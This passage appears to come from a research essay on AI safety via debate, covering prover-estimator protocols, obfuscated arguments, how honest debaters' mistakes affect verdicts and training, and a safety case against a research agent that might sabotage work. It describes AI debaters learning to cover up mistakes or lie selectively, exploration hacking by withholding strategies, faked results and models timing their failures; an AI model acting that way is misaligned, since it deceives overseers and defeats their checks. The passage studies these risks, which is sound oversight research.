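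If the same mistakes are scattered independently over trees with two subclaims per split and ten rounds, almost no tree will be free of mistakes, as with the foresighted liar. The theorem requires γ to be below one half, so it does not apply to this prover. For γ to fall to 1%, the prover could make only about one mistake in 200,000 answers.

The estimator can benefit from a mistake without any foresight, because the honest prover may lead the debate to it. In the completeness proof, the prover always picks the subclaim where the estimate looks furthest from the truth. Suppose the prover wrongly believes a subclaim is true, and the estimator is unsure and gives it a 50% probability. If the other estimates are close to what the prover believes, the prover picks this subclaim and bets "too low". If the judge rules that the subclaim is false, the prover loses 0.5. With ρ = 4 and two rounds,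 that equals its guaranteed gain from 32 debates without a mistake.

A prover that doubts its own answer can bet "about right" and lose nothing. This doesn't help when the prover is confident and wrong, which is also when the estimate looks most mistaken to it. The stakes make the penalty for such errors large in deep debates, so the equilibrium theorem built on this result allows the prover to fall short on only a share ε/ρ^(d+1) of inputs, or about one in 400,000 when ε is 1%, ρ is 4 and there are five rounds.

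### The honest arguments it turns away

Barnes, who helped identify the problem of obfuscated arguments, was impressed by the technical work but wrote in comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020. The difficulty in those examples is telling certain honest arguments apart from obfuscated ones. A protocol can always avoid accepting an obfuscated argument by rejecting every argument that might be one, but then it also rejects honest arguments that are long and fragile.

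Brown-Cohen and Irving accept that this happens. They describe stability as necessary "for usefulness, but not for safety". An honest prover loses if its true claim has only fragile arguments, and people then go without an answer that both debaters may know. A dishonest prover with a fragile argument for a false claim also loses. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* holds that this is unavoidable, because the protocol cannot tell true claims from false ones when their arguments are unstable.

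How serious a drawback this is depends on how often a true claim has at least one stable argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving point to claims with many independent pieces of evidence. Barnes conceded that the honest debaters in the 2020 experiments might have done better by relying more on independent evidence. But Barnes also thought counterexamples were easy to find, and cited one from Christiano in which a model that learned a language without ever seeing a translation might know what a sentence means but have no compact argument that would convince an outsider.

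The reply is strongest where a wrong answer would do more harm than no answer. It is weaker when an honest prover could have given a stable argument but made a mistake in it. The protocol penalises that prover too, which makes nobody safer if the original claim was true.

The safety guarantee may not hold if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. When a commenter on the post asked about this case, Irving answered that the protocol needs some assurance that "B knows what A knows", where A is the prover and B the estimator. If A is a much stronger or very different model, it may be able to steer the debate through arguments that B can't defend against. Giving the two roles to different models, in the hope that one will notice what the other misses, may therefore weaken the protection against liars.

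The theorem also proves only that a good enough estimator exists. The proof constructs one by gradient descent, which makes repeated small corrections, but each correction requires the true answers to the subclaims, which nobody would have in practice. Training has to find such an estimator some other way. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, made a first attempt at this with small Llama models on questions about long passages of text. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its probabilities were often close to 50% even though it had access to the passage. The prover didn't learn to exploit this, and its behavior barely changed during training. Many of its subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. Larger models might do better, but Guan and Hou did not get as far as testing the protocol on arguments with hidden flaws.

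## Whether an honest debater can recover from a mistake

When a debate reaches an honest prover's false subclaim, the prover has to break that subclaim into parts and may notice the mistake while doing so. Its options then depend on the rules of the debate, and under some rules telling the truth is its worst option.

### Telling the truth too late

Li and colleagues' protocol requires a prover's answers to lead to its claim. This stops a liar from dropping a position that has become hard to defend, but it also stops an honest prover from correcting a mistake, as when the prover remembers too late that 2 is prime.

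Suppose a treatment counts as effective if most of seven studies support it. A study supports it if most of the study's seven trials found an effect, and a trial counts as finding an effect if it meets most of seven criteria. The judge rules on one criterion for one trial, so the debate has three rounds. The sensitivity limit ρ is 4. Four studies support the treatment, so the claim that it is effective is true. However, the prover misreads a fifth, study C, and counts it as support too.

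1. The prover reports five supporting studies. The challenger draws one of the five at random, and it happens to be study C.
2. The prover goes through study C's trials and sees that only three found an effect. If it reports three, its answers contradict what it said about study C, and it loses immediately. If it invents a fourth, the answers fit and the sensitivity is exactly 4, which the rules allow. The challenger then draws one of the four. Three times out of four it draws a real success, and the prover is safely defending the truth again.
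3. If the challenger draws the invented success, the prover has to cover up once more. The trial meets three criteria and the prover reports four, so the judge looks at the false one a quarter of the time.

The prover that covers up its mistake loses only if both draws go against it, which happens one time in 16. It therefore wins about 94% of the time, while the prover that admits the mistake never wins. No cover-up can do better, because a prover defending a false claim with k rounds left loses at least ρ^(−k) of the time. A cover-up works at most 75% of the time with one round left and about 98% with three, so a prover gains most by covering up mistakes near the top of the argument.

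The treatment is effective, so covering up the mistake usually leads to the right verdict, while admitting it always leads to the wrong one. But a system trained on such debates would learn to invent evidence whenever it noticed its own mistake. It would also do better by not noticing the mistake than by admitting it, because a prover that miscounts study C's trials in good faith, and then miscounts the criteria too, has the same 94% chance as the one that lies.

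Ordinary standards of honesty don't settle what the prover should tell the judge here. In *Honest but Wrong*, Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026) consider a legal assistant who sincerely tells a client that the deadline for an appeal is 30 days, then learns that it is 15. They prove that a duty to be honest in each statement, judged at the time of speaking, never requires the assistant to retract the answer. They therefore add a second duty, not to let the listener go on believing what the speaker no longer believes. In Li and colleagues' protocol, a prover that has to defend its mistake can't stay silent, so the first duty is enough to forbid it from covering the mistake up. The second duty matters when the challenger draws a different study and the prover later realises that it was wrong about study C, because the rules give the prover no way to admit this and no incentive to do so.

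### Conceding the point

The 2020 rules of Barnes and colleagues let a debater give up a point if it acts early enough. When a debater cedes an objection, the objection becomes part of that debater's own argument. In the example, the challenger would object that study C doesn't support the treatment, the prover would agree, and four studies out of seven would remain. If the conclusion had needed every study, ceding one would have meant giving up the conclusion. If a debater instead challenges the objection and discovers its mistake a round later, it can no longer cede the objection.

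Barnes and colleagues weren't sure how a judge should treat a ceded point. If a debate ended with every objection ceded, they told the judge to assume that each ceded objection would probably have proved valid and that there were no obvious objections to anything else. But they were "pretty sure" that this was the wrong way to update, because a debater decides whether to cede by comparing its chances of winning either way. Suppose an honest debater would win 80% of the time after ceding an objection and 70% of the time after challenging it. It should cede, even though the judge would probably have rejected the objection. The 80% itself depends on how heavily the judge counts a ceded point against the debater, so the judge and the debaters each need to predict how the other will behave.

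An opponent's silence is hard to interpret for similar reasons. In *How should AI debate be judged?* (abramdemski, 2020), Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, asked how judges should decide debates. Christiano answered that if nobody challenges a statement, the judge should assume that its author could have defended it in the remaining rounds. He said that how much the judge can learn about the truth from this was "basically the open research question", and with no rounds left the judge can learn nothing from it. An honest mistake therefore gains some credibility when the opponent overlooks it.

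In the same discussion, Christiano described newer rules that OpenAI was then using. After a dispute over a subclaim, the debaters return to the original question and make new arguments, and one of them may now realise that it should concede. A debater that made an untenable claim is still eventually penalised for it, on top of whatever it won or lost in the dispute.

The trap remains if that penalty is too large. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and the prover in the example would still win if it admitted its mistake about study C. Admitting the mistake is then worth 1 minus the penalty, and covering it up is worth 15/16, so any penalty above 1/16 makes the cover-up more attractive again. With three rounds left, the limit would be 1/64. The designers could instead impose an extra penalty on debaters whose cover-up fails, but the judge can't tell a failed cover-up from a second honest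 mistake, so this extra penalty would also fall on debaters who never noticed anything wrong.

### Going back to an earlier round

Barnes and colleagues also let debaters replay part of a debate, because cross-examination requires a copy of a debater from an earlier round, which a human debater can't supply. If a debater answered a question about an earlier round in a way the opponent didn't expect, the two went back to that round. The debater confirmed the answer, and they continued from there, with the opponent free to choose different moves.

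The replay was meant to hold debaters to their answers, and the opponent called for it. But a similar rule could help a debater that notices its own mistake. The prover could withdraw study C, return to the first round and continue with the four studies that do support the treatment.

A dishonest debater who expected to lose could use the same rule to go back again and again, so that the debate never advanced. Barnes and colleagues relied on good faith to prevent this. They accepted that because they were only using people to imitate a mechanism meant for AI systems. A trained AI debater would not show the same good faith.

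A single replay would help the honest side more than the liar, but it would also make the liar much harder to catch. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, a liar that tells as few lies as possible loses one debate in 64. If it can restart once when it is about to lose, it loses one in 4,096. An honest prover with an error rate of 0.1% loses about 0.3% of debates without a replay and about one in 110,000 with one, provided that its mistakes in the replay are independent of those in the first attempt. The replay therefore raises the ratio of the liar's loss rate to the honest prover's from about 5 to about 27, but the judge has to watch 64 times as many debates to see the liar lose, and with unlimited replays neither side would ever lose.

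A better rule could exploit a difference between the honest prover and a liar. When the honest prover withdraws study C, its other answers still support its claim. If only three studies support the treatment and a liar has reported four, the liar can't withdraw the false one without inventing another. If withdrawn answers had to stay withdrawn, the liar would run out of false answers after four attempts, though it would have far more to try in a debate over 99 papers.

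### Players who fight on from a lost position

A debater who covers up a mistake keeps arguing in the hope that the opponent will slip, as any losing player might. Demski's post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* argues that this threatens debate as a whole. If the judge names a single winner at the end, a losing player has nothing more to lose by lying. If that player can always find something plausible to say, whoever speaks last may win.

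Demski proposed a running score in which a player who seems to refute the previous argument gains 1 point and its opponent loses 2. Conceding scores 0. In Demski's example, someone asks how to spend $100 and one AI suggests a kitten. The other objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests donuts for colleagues instead. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for donuts. The second then concedes, so it doesn't have to defend its bad objection. Each player has gained 1 point and lost 2, so both finish on −1, even though the first AI's suggestion survived.

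The penalty has to be larger than the gain. Let r be the chance that the opponent gets to refute a bluff and succeeds. If the penalty were 1 point, a bluff would earn 1 − r on average, which is never worse than conceding. With a penalty of 2 points it earns

1 − 2r

so bluffing is worse than conceding as long as opponents refute more than half of all bluffs. Past mistakes don't affect this calculation, because points already lost stay lost whatever the player does next. A player who has said one false thing therefore has no extra reason to say another, and that removes the trap in Li and colleagues' rules. The scheme doesn't work against obfuscated arguments, where r is close to zero.

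Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments, mainly arguing that a player who keeps arguing doesn't necessarily win. If false rebuttals run out before the debate does, the honest side gets the last word, and honesty is still the best strategy under ordinary win-or-lose scoring. Shah also found a serious flaw in the new scoring. The first player could open with a lie, and the second might recognise it but keep quiet for fear of losing 2 points to a convincing false rebuttal. Speaking up is worthwhile only if the chance of such a rebuttal is below one half. Demski agreed that this was "really bad". Shah added that if every statement, true or false, has a convincing rebuttal, no scoring rule can make honesty the only stable outcome, because nothing in the game distinguishes honesty from dishonesty.

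Demski gave up most of the case for the new scoring and said so in a note added to the post, but also raised a problem with the old scoring. A player that is honest until it would have to concede, and then lies, does no worse than an honest player against opponents who refute every lie, and does better against opponents who sometimes miss one. Shah accepted that honesty could be a weak equilibrium, meaning that players lose nothing by departing from it.

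Shah's defense of win-or-lose scoring applies to debaters that play optimally, and Shah acknowledged that real systems might sometimes fail to find the honest answer and do better by making something up. Demski's half-honest player is the prover that covers up for study C. So the worry behind the proposed remedy applies to debaters that make mistakes, even though the remedy failed. Shah and Demski eventually agreed that a case for debate could rest on lies being harder to find than honest refutations while the systems are learning, though Demski thought it would be hard to become confident in that assumption.

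Demski also worried that having to correct errors would take away the power that makes debate attractive. In the analysis by Irving and colleagues, extra rounds let the judge settle harder questions. In Demski's version, the later rounds only undo the effects of misleading statements, so the judge must be able to check the opening answer once those effects are removed. That limits debate to problems in NP instead of the much larger class PSPACE. Demski had in mind errors made by the judge, such as approving any travel route described as "democratic" without checking its length.

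Correcting the debaters' own mistakes similarly reduces how much a debate can cover, since a round spent on a correction doesn't narrow the dispute. If every second round of a twenty-round debate goes to corrections, the remaining ten rounds of halving cover about a thousand leaves instead of a million. Demski suggested making up for some of this loss by letting the judge consult an earlier debate system that had already proved trustworthy.

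### Allowing a few losses

Another approach is to leave the rules of each debate alone and stop treating one loss as decisive. Li and colleagues' protocol has to repeat the debate anyway. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, a liar loses at least 1/64 of runs, or about 1.6%, so the number of runs needed to catch it with 99% probability is

ln(0.01) / ln(63/64) ≈ 293

Now take an honest prover with an error rate of 0.1% that loses whenever the draw picks one of its wrong answers. Its chance of getting through all 293 runs is

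(0.999³)^293 ≈ 0.41

If one loss is enough to reject the claim, this prover fails on 59% of the true claims it defends, even though 99.9% of its answers are correct.

The honest prover still loses much less often than the liar, in 0.3% of runs against at least 1.6%. A judge can tell the two apart by counting losses over about 1,110 runs and rejecting the claim if the prover loses nine or more. The honest prover loses three or four on average and reaches nine less than 1% of the time, while the liar loses about 17 and stays below nine about 1% of the time. Each run needs one human judgment, so this takes nearly four times as many judgments as before.

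The last column of the table gives the number of runs needed to keep both kinds of wrong verdict to about 1%. This number rises steeply as the honest prover's loss rate approaches the liar's.

| Honest error rate | Chance of surviving 293 runs without a loss | Runs needed if the judge counts losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 92% | about 420 |
| 0.1% | 41% | about 1,110 |
| 0.2% | 17% | about 2,350 |
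| 0.4% | 3% | about 22,000 |

If the honest prover's error rate is above about 0.5%, it may lose as often as the liar, and then more runs can't tell them apart. This limit can be much lower if the prover also loses because its answers contradict the agreed rule. In the worst case, a prover with an error rate of 0.1% then loses 1.5% of runs, and distinguishing that from the liar's 1.6% would take more than 800,000 runs.

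Counting losses also weakens the prover's incentive to cover up mistakes, but only if its reward depends solely on the final verdict. Admitting the mistake about study C now uses up one of the eight losses the judge permits. A prover that covers up whenever it can would lose about 0.13% of runs instead of 0.3%, but its chance of a favorable verdict would rise by less than one percentage point. If it earned a reward for each run separately, its incentive to cover up would be as strong as before.

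### When the same mistake comes back

All these figures assume that the prover's mistakes are independent from run to run, but a prover that misreads a paper once may well misread it every time.

If the prover counts 66 of 99 papers in favor of a true claim but has misread one, the challenger has a 1 in 66 chance in each run of drawing the misread paper in the first round. When that happens, the prover looks at the paper more closely, sees the mistake, admits it and loses. That alone gives it a loss rate of 1.5%, almost the same as the liar's minimum. Over 1,110 runs it would lose about 17 times, and the judge would reject the claim.

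You can't tell this from the prover's average error rate. At a rate of 0.1%, the prover misreads at least one of the 66 papers on about 6% of questions. On the other 94%, it makes no mistake at this level and easily passes. Repeating the debate more often doesn't help with the 6%, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the high loss rate. Recurring mistakes further down do less damage. If each paper splits into 99 parts, of which the prover relies on 66, the draw reaches any particular one of those parts about once in 4,400 runs. There are thousands of these parts, so the wrong ones add up to about the same loss rate on every question. An honest prover should therefore take the most care with its first-round answers.

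An honest prover could also correct its answers between runs. Li and colleagues' bound holds for any strategy, so a liar loses at least 1/64 of runs whatever it has learned from earlier ones, as long as the draws are fresh. The judge can therefore let the prover change its answers after a loss without weakening the bound. An honest prover that has misread one paper then loses one run because of it and drops that paper from its count. Its corrected answers still have to pass the sensitivity check, so it needs a few spare supporting papers. A liar that drops a false paper still has a false claim to support, so some of its other answers must be false too.

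This works for mistakes that the prover can recognise when it looks more closely, and for scattered ones. But if the prover has misunderstood a statistical term that a dozen papers use, it may correct the resulting mistakes one at a time and use up its eight permitted losses before it works out that they share a cause.

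## Whether training needs the honest side to win every debate

A judge who relies on debate to settle one question needs the right verdict on that question. Training instead runs debates on many questions and, after each batch, adjusts the network slightly towards whatever earned more reward. If a truthful debater makes a mistake and loses, the network shifts a little in the wrong direction, but later debates can correct this.

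### Noise and bias in the reward

Suppose a debater wins 95% of its debates when it defends the truth and 40% when it defends a falsehood. With five debates of each kind, it will win more often when defending the truth about 97% of the time. If careless mistakes lower its win rate when defending the truth to 45%, it takes about 530 debates of each kind for the truth to come out ahead 95% of the time. These unpredictable losses add noise to the reward, and training needs about a hundred times as many debates, but it still favors defending the truth.

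Suppose instead that a debater has the same 95% average, but its losses are concentrated in one kind of question. It wins 99% of the time on most questions, but only 19% of the time on the one in twenty that depends on converting units, because opponents have learned to steer the debate to the conversion. If a falsehood still wins 40% of the time on those questions, lying earns more reward there than telling the truth. The reward is now biased, and running more debates reinforces the lying. A network that can't distinguish the two kinds of question would stay honest on both, since the truth wins far more often overall, but a more capable network can learn to lie only on the questions that involve unit conversion.

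Buhl and colleagues say that the judge's random errors cancel out over training but its systematic errors do not. The same applies to the debaters' mistakes. But the judge is not trying to make errors, whereas the opponent is rewarded for causing the honest debater's mistakes. Mistakes that are random early in training can therefore become systematic once the opponent learns where they tend to happen.

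Training also changes the honest side. The network can recover the lost reward by converting units correctly or by arguing without them, and either would be an improvement. It can also recover some of the reward by giving the false answer. The average win rate doesn't show which of these it will learn.

### How close to equilibrium training has to get

Following training step by step is hard, so theorists usually study where it should end up. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* does this for the protocol in which a prover bets that an estimator's probabilities are too high or too low. It proves a result about a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player (here the prover) commits to a strategy and the other then responds to it.

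The same small number, ε/ρ^(d+1), limits all three of the theorem's main conditions. As before, ρ is the stability limit, d is the number of rounds and ε is an error parameter that the designers choose.

- Each player's average reward is within ε/ρ^(d+1) of the best it could get in its role.
- The prover is able to answer every question in the argument correctly, except on at most that share of inputs.
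- The argument is ρ-stable, except on at most that share of inputs.

If all three hold, then

P(the prover's answer to the original question is correct) > 1 − 5ε

With ε at 1%, the prover is right more than 95% of the time. The table shows how small ε/ρ^(d+1) then has to be.

| Rounds | ρ = 2 | ρ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 in 10,000 | 6 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 6 in 10,000 | 4 in 100,000 |
| 5 | 2 in 10,000 | 2 in a million |
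| 10 | 5 in a million | 2 in a billion |

The 5ε comes from comparing the prover's reward with the reward it could have got by being honest. Rewards here are in units of 1/ρ^(d+1), the reward an honest prover gets on an ordinary input. An honest prover can average at least 1 − 2ε, where the 2ε covers inputs on which its answers fail or the argument isn't stable. A prover that is wrong on a share γ of inputs can average at most 1 − γ + ε against a well-chosen estimator. Each player may also fall up to ε short of its best, which adds another 2ε, so γ must be below 5ε.

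At ten rounds, no one could show that a real training run had come within two billionths of an equilibrium. Training might still succeed, because the theorem gives only a sufficient condition, and debaters much further from equilibrium may still be honest. The proof also assumes the worst case, a loss of the full final stake of 1, on every input where the prover has a wrong answer somewhere. In practice the loss on such an input may be much smaller.

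With three rounds and ρ = 4, an honest prover earns 1/256 on an ordinary input, and a prover that always lies earns about nothing against a good estimator. If each honest mistake loses a full stake, honesty still earns more than lying as long as mistakes affect fewer than about 0.4% of inputs, which is a hundred times the share the theorem allows. If the average mistake loses a tenth of a stake, the limit rises to nearly 4%. An honest prover can therefore have an incentive to stay honest at mistake rates well above those the theorem covers.

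Some of the strictness is unavoidable, though. A prover could always give the wrong answer to the original question and then always bet "about right". It would never lose a bet, so it would miss only the 1/256 that the honest prover earns. If "close to equilibrium" allowed a gap slightly larger than that, this prover would qualify despite never being right. At ten rounds, the gap would only have to exceed about one in four million. In this protocol, any guarantee based purely on closeness to equilibrium has to allow a smaller gap as depth increases, because the reward for a correct answer shrinks.

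The theorem also assumes that the estimator is large enough to respond well. The proof's upper bound on the required size grows with the inverse square of the tolerance, which shrinks as rounds are added. When ρ is 4, going from three rounds to ten multiplies the bound by about three billion, though a trained estimator might not need to be nearly that large.

### How many debates it takes to see a signal

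A correct incentive is of little use if it rarely appears in training. In naive recursive debate, a challenger who can't locate the flaw picks one of q subclaims at random in each round, so it takes about q^d debates of d rounds to catch a liar once. With stable arguments, according to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, about ρ^d debates are enough to get a useful signal. The table compares the two counts for ten subclaims per round and ρ = 4, a value that would cover a majority vote in which seven of the ten subclaims are true.

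| Rounds | Naive recursion, q^d | Stable arguments, ρ^d |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 64 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 10 billion | about a million |

These figures count debates until the first useful event, which is the right measure if an honest debater never loses but is too optimistic if it makes mistakes. Suppose a prover in a five-round debate loses 5% of the time through its own mistakes, whether or not it is lying, and that lying adds another 1 in 1,024 chance of losing. A single loss is then almost no evidence that the prover lied. It takes about 270,000 debates with an honest prover, and as many with a lying one, for the honest prover to have fewer losses 95% of the time. Unpredictable mistakes looked harmless when honesty had a large advantage, but they greatly increase the number of debates needed when the advantage is small. Once mistakes cause most of the losses, that number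 grows roughly with the square of ρ^d.

Stable arguments still help a great deal. With naive recursion, lying would add only 1 loss in 100,000, and the same calculation gives about 2.6 billion debates.

The prover's average reward is one way to check whether training has worked. With three rounds and ρ = 4, a prover at the honest equilibrium should average about 0.0039. If the average settles clearly below that, the prover is either giving wrong answers or failing to find stable arguments for right ones. A high average is reassuring only if the estimator is strong, because a dishonest prover can win large bets against a weak one. For this reason, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* recommends updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover.

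Li and colleagues see this dependence on a well-trained opponent as a weakness. Their own protocol avoids it because its honest strategy is best against any opponent, and they expect this to make training much more stable. The advantage is smaller for a prover that makes mistakes, because the protocol can reward it for hiding them.

### Whether the reward pulls a dishonest debater towards honesty

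Training also has to be able to reach the equilibrium. A network starts out making many false claims, and it improves only if making slightly fewer earns slightly more reward. This is why Barnes and colleagues worried about a judge who rewards only complete honesty.

Suppose a debater makes 20 statements per debate and earns a reward only if all of them are true. If half its statements are false, it gets through a debate without a false one about once in a million tries. Cutting the share of false statements to 40% raises this to about four in 100,000, so the debater still earns almost nothing despite a large improvement. A debater that cuts its share from 5% to 4%, however, raises its share of flawless debates from 36% to 44%. Training with such a judge can therefore improve a debater that is already accurate, but an inaccurate one earns rewards too rarely to learn from them.

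A commenter on the post by Barnes and colleagues replied that competition can provide the missing incentive to be honest. If both debaters are dishonest and many debates end when one catches the other in a lie, the more blatant liar will usually be caught first, so a debater does better by lying less even when neither side is close to honest.

A simple model shows how strong this pull is. In each round, one debater makes a false statement that its opponent catches with probability x, and the other does so with probability y. Whoever is caught first loses. If both are caught in the same round, or neither is caught by the end, a coin toss decides. The first debater's chance of winning is then

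1/2 + (y − x)/2 × (average number of rounds played)

In a ten-round debate where both debaters start with a 20% dishonesty rate, one that cuts its rate to 19% wins 51.4% of the time. When both start at 2%, a cut to 1% raises its chance of winning to 54.4%, because the debates last longer. Debaters have an incentive to be more honest at every level of dishonesty, and it gets stronger as they become more honest.

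In the same model, an honest debater can make some mistakes as long as it gets caught less often than its opponent. For example, an honest debater that makes a catchable mistake in 1% of rounds beats a liar that makes one in 20% of rounds about 91% of the time.

But x and y count only the false statements that the opponent catches, so a debater earns the same reward for telling fewer lies as for telling lies that are harder to catch. If obfuscated arguments are easy to learn, competition may produce them instead of honesty. The commenter also pointed out that much depends on how judges treat irrelevant errors, because a debater who is losing on one point will start to argue that the point doesn't matter. Punishing every error pushes debaters to be accurate but also penalizes honest ones for irrelevant slips, while excusing irrelevant errors lets liars avoid punishment by arguing that their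 false statements were irrelevant.

The reply shows that training can still have a direction when honesty is all-or-nothing, as long as the debaters are about equally bad and can catch each other's lies. It doesn't establish that this direction is towards honesty.

### A safety case that allows for some errors

Suppose training does end near an honest equilibrium, and the system is still wrong some of the time. Buhl and colleagues work out what a developer could then claim. Their sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The argument rests on four claims:

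1. Training has brought the system to an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During use, the error rate does not drift above a slightly higher level, ε.
4. An error rate of ε is too low for the system to cause an unacceptable outcome.

The step from equilibrium to error rate in the second claim requires both a proof and evidence. The proof has to show that debate near equilibrium gives the same answers as a slightly disturbed version of the ideal debate, which explores every branch and would take too much computation to run. The equilibrium theorem for prover-estimator debate is meant to provide this proof. The developer also needs evidence that the ideal debate would usually be right, even when slightly disturbed. No theorem about debate can supply that evidence, because it depends on human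 judgment and on whether people can reach the truth by breaking questions into parts.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the first claim is currently weak. Rewards that have stopped rising suggest that training has converged, but it may have reached only a local equilibrium, where no small change would help either player but a large one would. They are most concerned about *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain successful strategies so that training won't reinforce them. A debater might hold back a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about, and this deliberate loss can look just like an honest mistake. One test they suggest is to keep the prover fixed and train its opponent further, to see whether the prover's reward falls.

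The third claim relies on continuing to train the system while it works, with debates about its actual answers and actions. Let L be the most harm that a single decision can do, k the number of decisions between one round of retraining and the next, and T the total number of decisions. Compared with a fully aligned system, the total loss is then at most on the order of

L × k × √T + L × ε′ × T

The first term comes from retraining only every k decisions. Averaged over all decisions, it shrinks toward zero as T grows. The second term comes from the errors that remain at equilibrium, and its average stays at Lε′ however long the system runs. With k = 100 and ε′ = 1%, and ignoring constant factors, the two terms are equal at 100 million decisions, after which the remaining errors contribute more than the delay in retraining.

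This is why the argument works only where L is small. If one bad decision can ruin everything, a 1% error rate is too high, because the agent will make a bad decision about once in every hundred. Buhl and colleagues therefore put the agent in an offline datacentre, let it work for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and reset the datacentre after each session. They also assume that every error is as harmful as a hostile expert could make it, and that sabotage requires at least Z bad actions in the same session.

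For example, suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions per session, 1% of them are bad, and sabotage requires 30 bad actions in one session. A typical session contains about ten. If bad actions occur independently, a session contains 30 or more about once in five million sessions.

The agent's final paper gets an extra check. A separately trained version of the system debates the paper n times, and the developers use the paper only if every verdict is favorable. If a good paper wins each debate 95% of the time and a false one wins 40% of the time, requiring ten wins in ten independent debates lets through about one false paper in 10,000 but also rejects 40% of the good ones. Losing one debate in twenty through honest mistakes does little harm during training. Under this rule, the same mistakes waste much of the system's work, although they don't make it less safe. If a false paper contains a flaw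 that fools the debaters in the same way every time, repeating the debate adds no protection.

### Errors that a model can time

The one-in-five-million figure assumes that errors occur at random. An agent that behaves perfectly in 99 sessions and badly throughout the hundredth also has an error rate of 1%, but it reaches 30 bad actions in one session out of every hundred. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), where Buhl and colleagues wrote their sketch, raised this problem in its 2025 research agenda. Learning theory usually treats the failures that remain after training as random draws from the data, but a sufficiently advanced model might choose when to fail. Retraining between decisions helps only if debate identifies the bad actions as bad.

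An honest debater's mistakes and a dishonest one's can therefore use up the same error budget but carry very different risks. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems, proposes building this difference into the theory. Most real arguments have at least one fragile point. A debater might begin by restating the question in more detail, and a wrong restatement would spoil everything that follows, however much evidence comes later. A liar would target that point, while an accidental error is no more likely to fall there than anywhere else. UK AISI's intuition is that avoiding deliberate mistakes should require less stability than avoiding all mistakes, but nobody has yet turned this into a theorem. Such a theorem would help honest provers most where errors are independent, because the stability limit ρ guards against the worst pattern of errors, which accidents rarely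 form.

The same list includes the question of whether a less accurate prover would be enough. The corrected equilibrium theorem of July 2026 leaves this open.

Other problems concern whether training reaches equilibrium. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* includes the questions of whether theory can detect that a model is stuck at a local minimum, and whether some critical learning rate (the size of each training step) guarantees that debate training converges to an equilibrium where honesty is optimal. With large steps, noise from individual verdicts can keep pushing the players away from equilibrium, which matters when the tolerance is a few parts in a billion. *Learning Theory* also raises the possibility of limiting what a system can do when it fails, since its error rate will never be exactly zero.

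An approximate equilibrium may not be the right description of imperfect players. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* suggests that other models of limited rationality might predict different outcomes for debate. In one standard economic model, players choose better options more often but don't always choose the best one. Suppose an extra 0.01 in average reward makes a player about 2.7 times as likely to choose an option. In the prover-estimator game with ρ = 4 and three rounds, a correct answer earns 1/256 more than a wrong one, so this player would answer correctly about 60% of the time. With ten rounds, it would choose almost at random. A correct answer earns more in both cases, but the difference is too small for this player to choose it reliably.

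Debate could also make room for honest mistakes by guaranteeing less. The existing theorems aim for correct answers, but UK AISI suggests a weaker target. Roughly, a system would count as honest if no simple procedure built from its own abilities could tell its right answers from its wrong ones much better than chance. A prover that says there are three primes up to 10 would fail this test if it also says, when asked, that 2 is prime. But a prover could pass if it misunderstands a statistical term everywhere it appears and has no way of discovering the mistake. Its answer would still be wrong, but it would be the system's best guess.

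## How often honest debaters lose through their own mistakes in experiments

None of the experiments described here deliberately varied the honest side's error rate, so they cannot show how the honest advantage falls as that rate rises. The evidence is indirect and comes mostly from researchers reading debates that the honest side lost and noting what went wrong. Most of those debates were not recursive.

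### The physics debates of 2019 and 2020

The human debates that Barnes and colleagues ran at OpenAI in 2019 come closest to the theory because the later ones were recursive. One person honestly defended the correct answer to a physics puzzle, while another defended a clearly worse answer. The judge had at most ten minutes to read the debate, and the researchers aimed for correct verdicts more than 90% of the time.

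The earliest debates, in free text and without recursion, did not work reliably even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The honest debater often knew where the flaw was but couldn't make the opponent talk about it. The honest debater also seemed to do worse when the liar chose how to break the problem down and the honest debater could only attack that breakdown. Letting the liar choose the breakdown is a kind of mistake by the honest debater, although it involves no false statement. The recursive rules guard against it by making both sides present an argument.

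How often the honest side lost is unclear. Barnes and colleagues gave up statistical comparisons to change the rules faster, and focused on describing the problems they found. In 2021 Barnes told Filan, who hosts an AI safety podcast, that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for this work.

The honest argument trees that Barnes and Christiano drew give a rough idea of the error rate. In the iceberg tree, the honest side would probably have lost one node out of just over twenty, an error rate of about 5%. At that rate, a prover would survive five rounds only 77% of the time against a liar who picks at random. Two other trees had around thirty nodes with less than half of the argument expanded, so a full tree might have sixty nodes, three of which the honest side couldn't defend. This estimate rests on one bad node in one tree, but it suggests that a 1% error rate may be optimistic for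 people.

The honest debater could also lose at a leaf without saying anything false. The debaters stated probabilities, and in those two larger trees their widest disagreement at a leaf was between about 100% and 96%. Suppose the honest debater says 99.9% and the liar says 96%. The scoring rule compares both figures with the judge's own, and the honest debater scores better only if the judge is more than 98.9% sure of the claim. A judge who is 98% sure of a true claim would therefore side with the liar. Barnes and Christiano thought it was probably unreasonable to expect 99% confidence from a judge. Saying 99% instead of 99.9% would have helped the honest debater slightly, because the judge would then have needed to be only 97.8% sure.

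Barnes later conceded that these debaters could have relied more on independent evidence. If so, some of the fragility came from an honest mistake in choosing the argument.

### Debates over short stories

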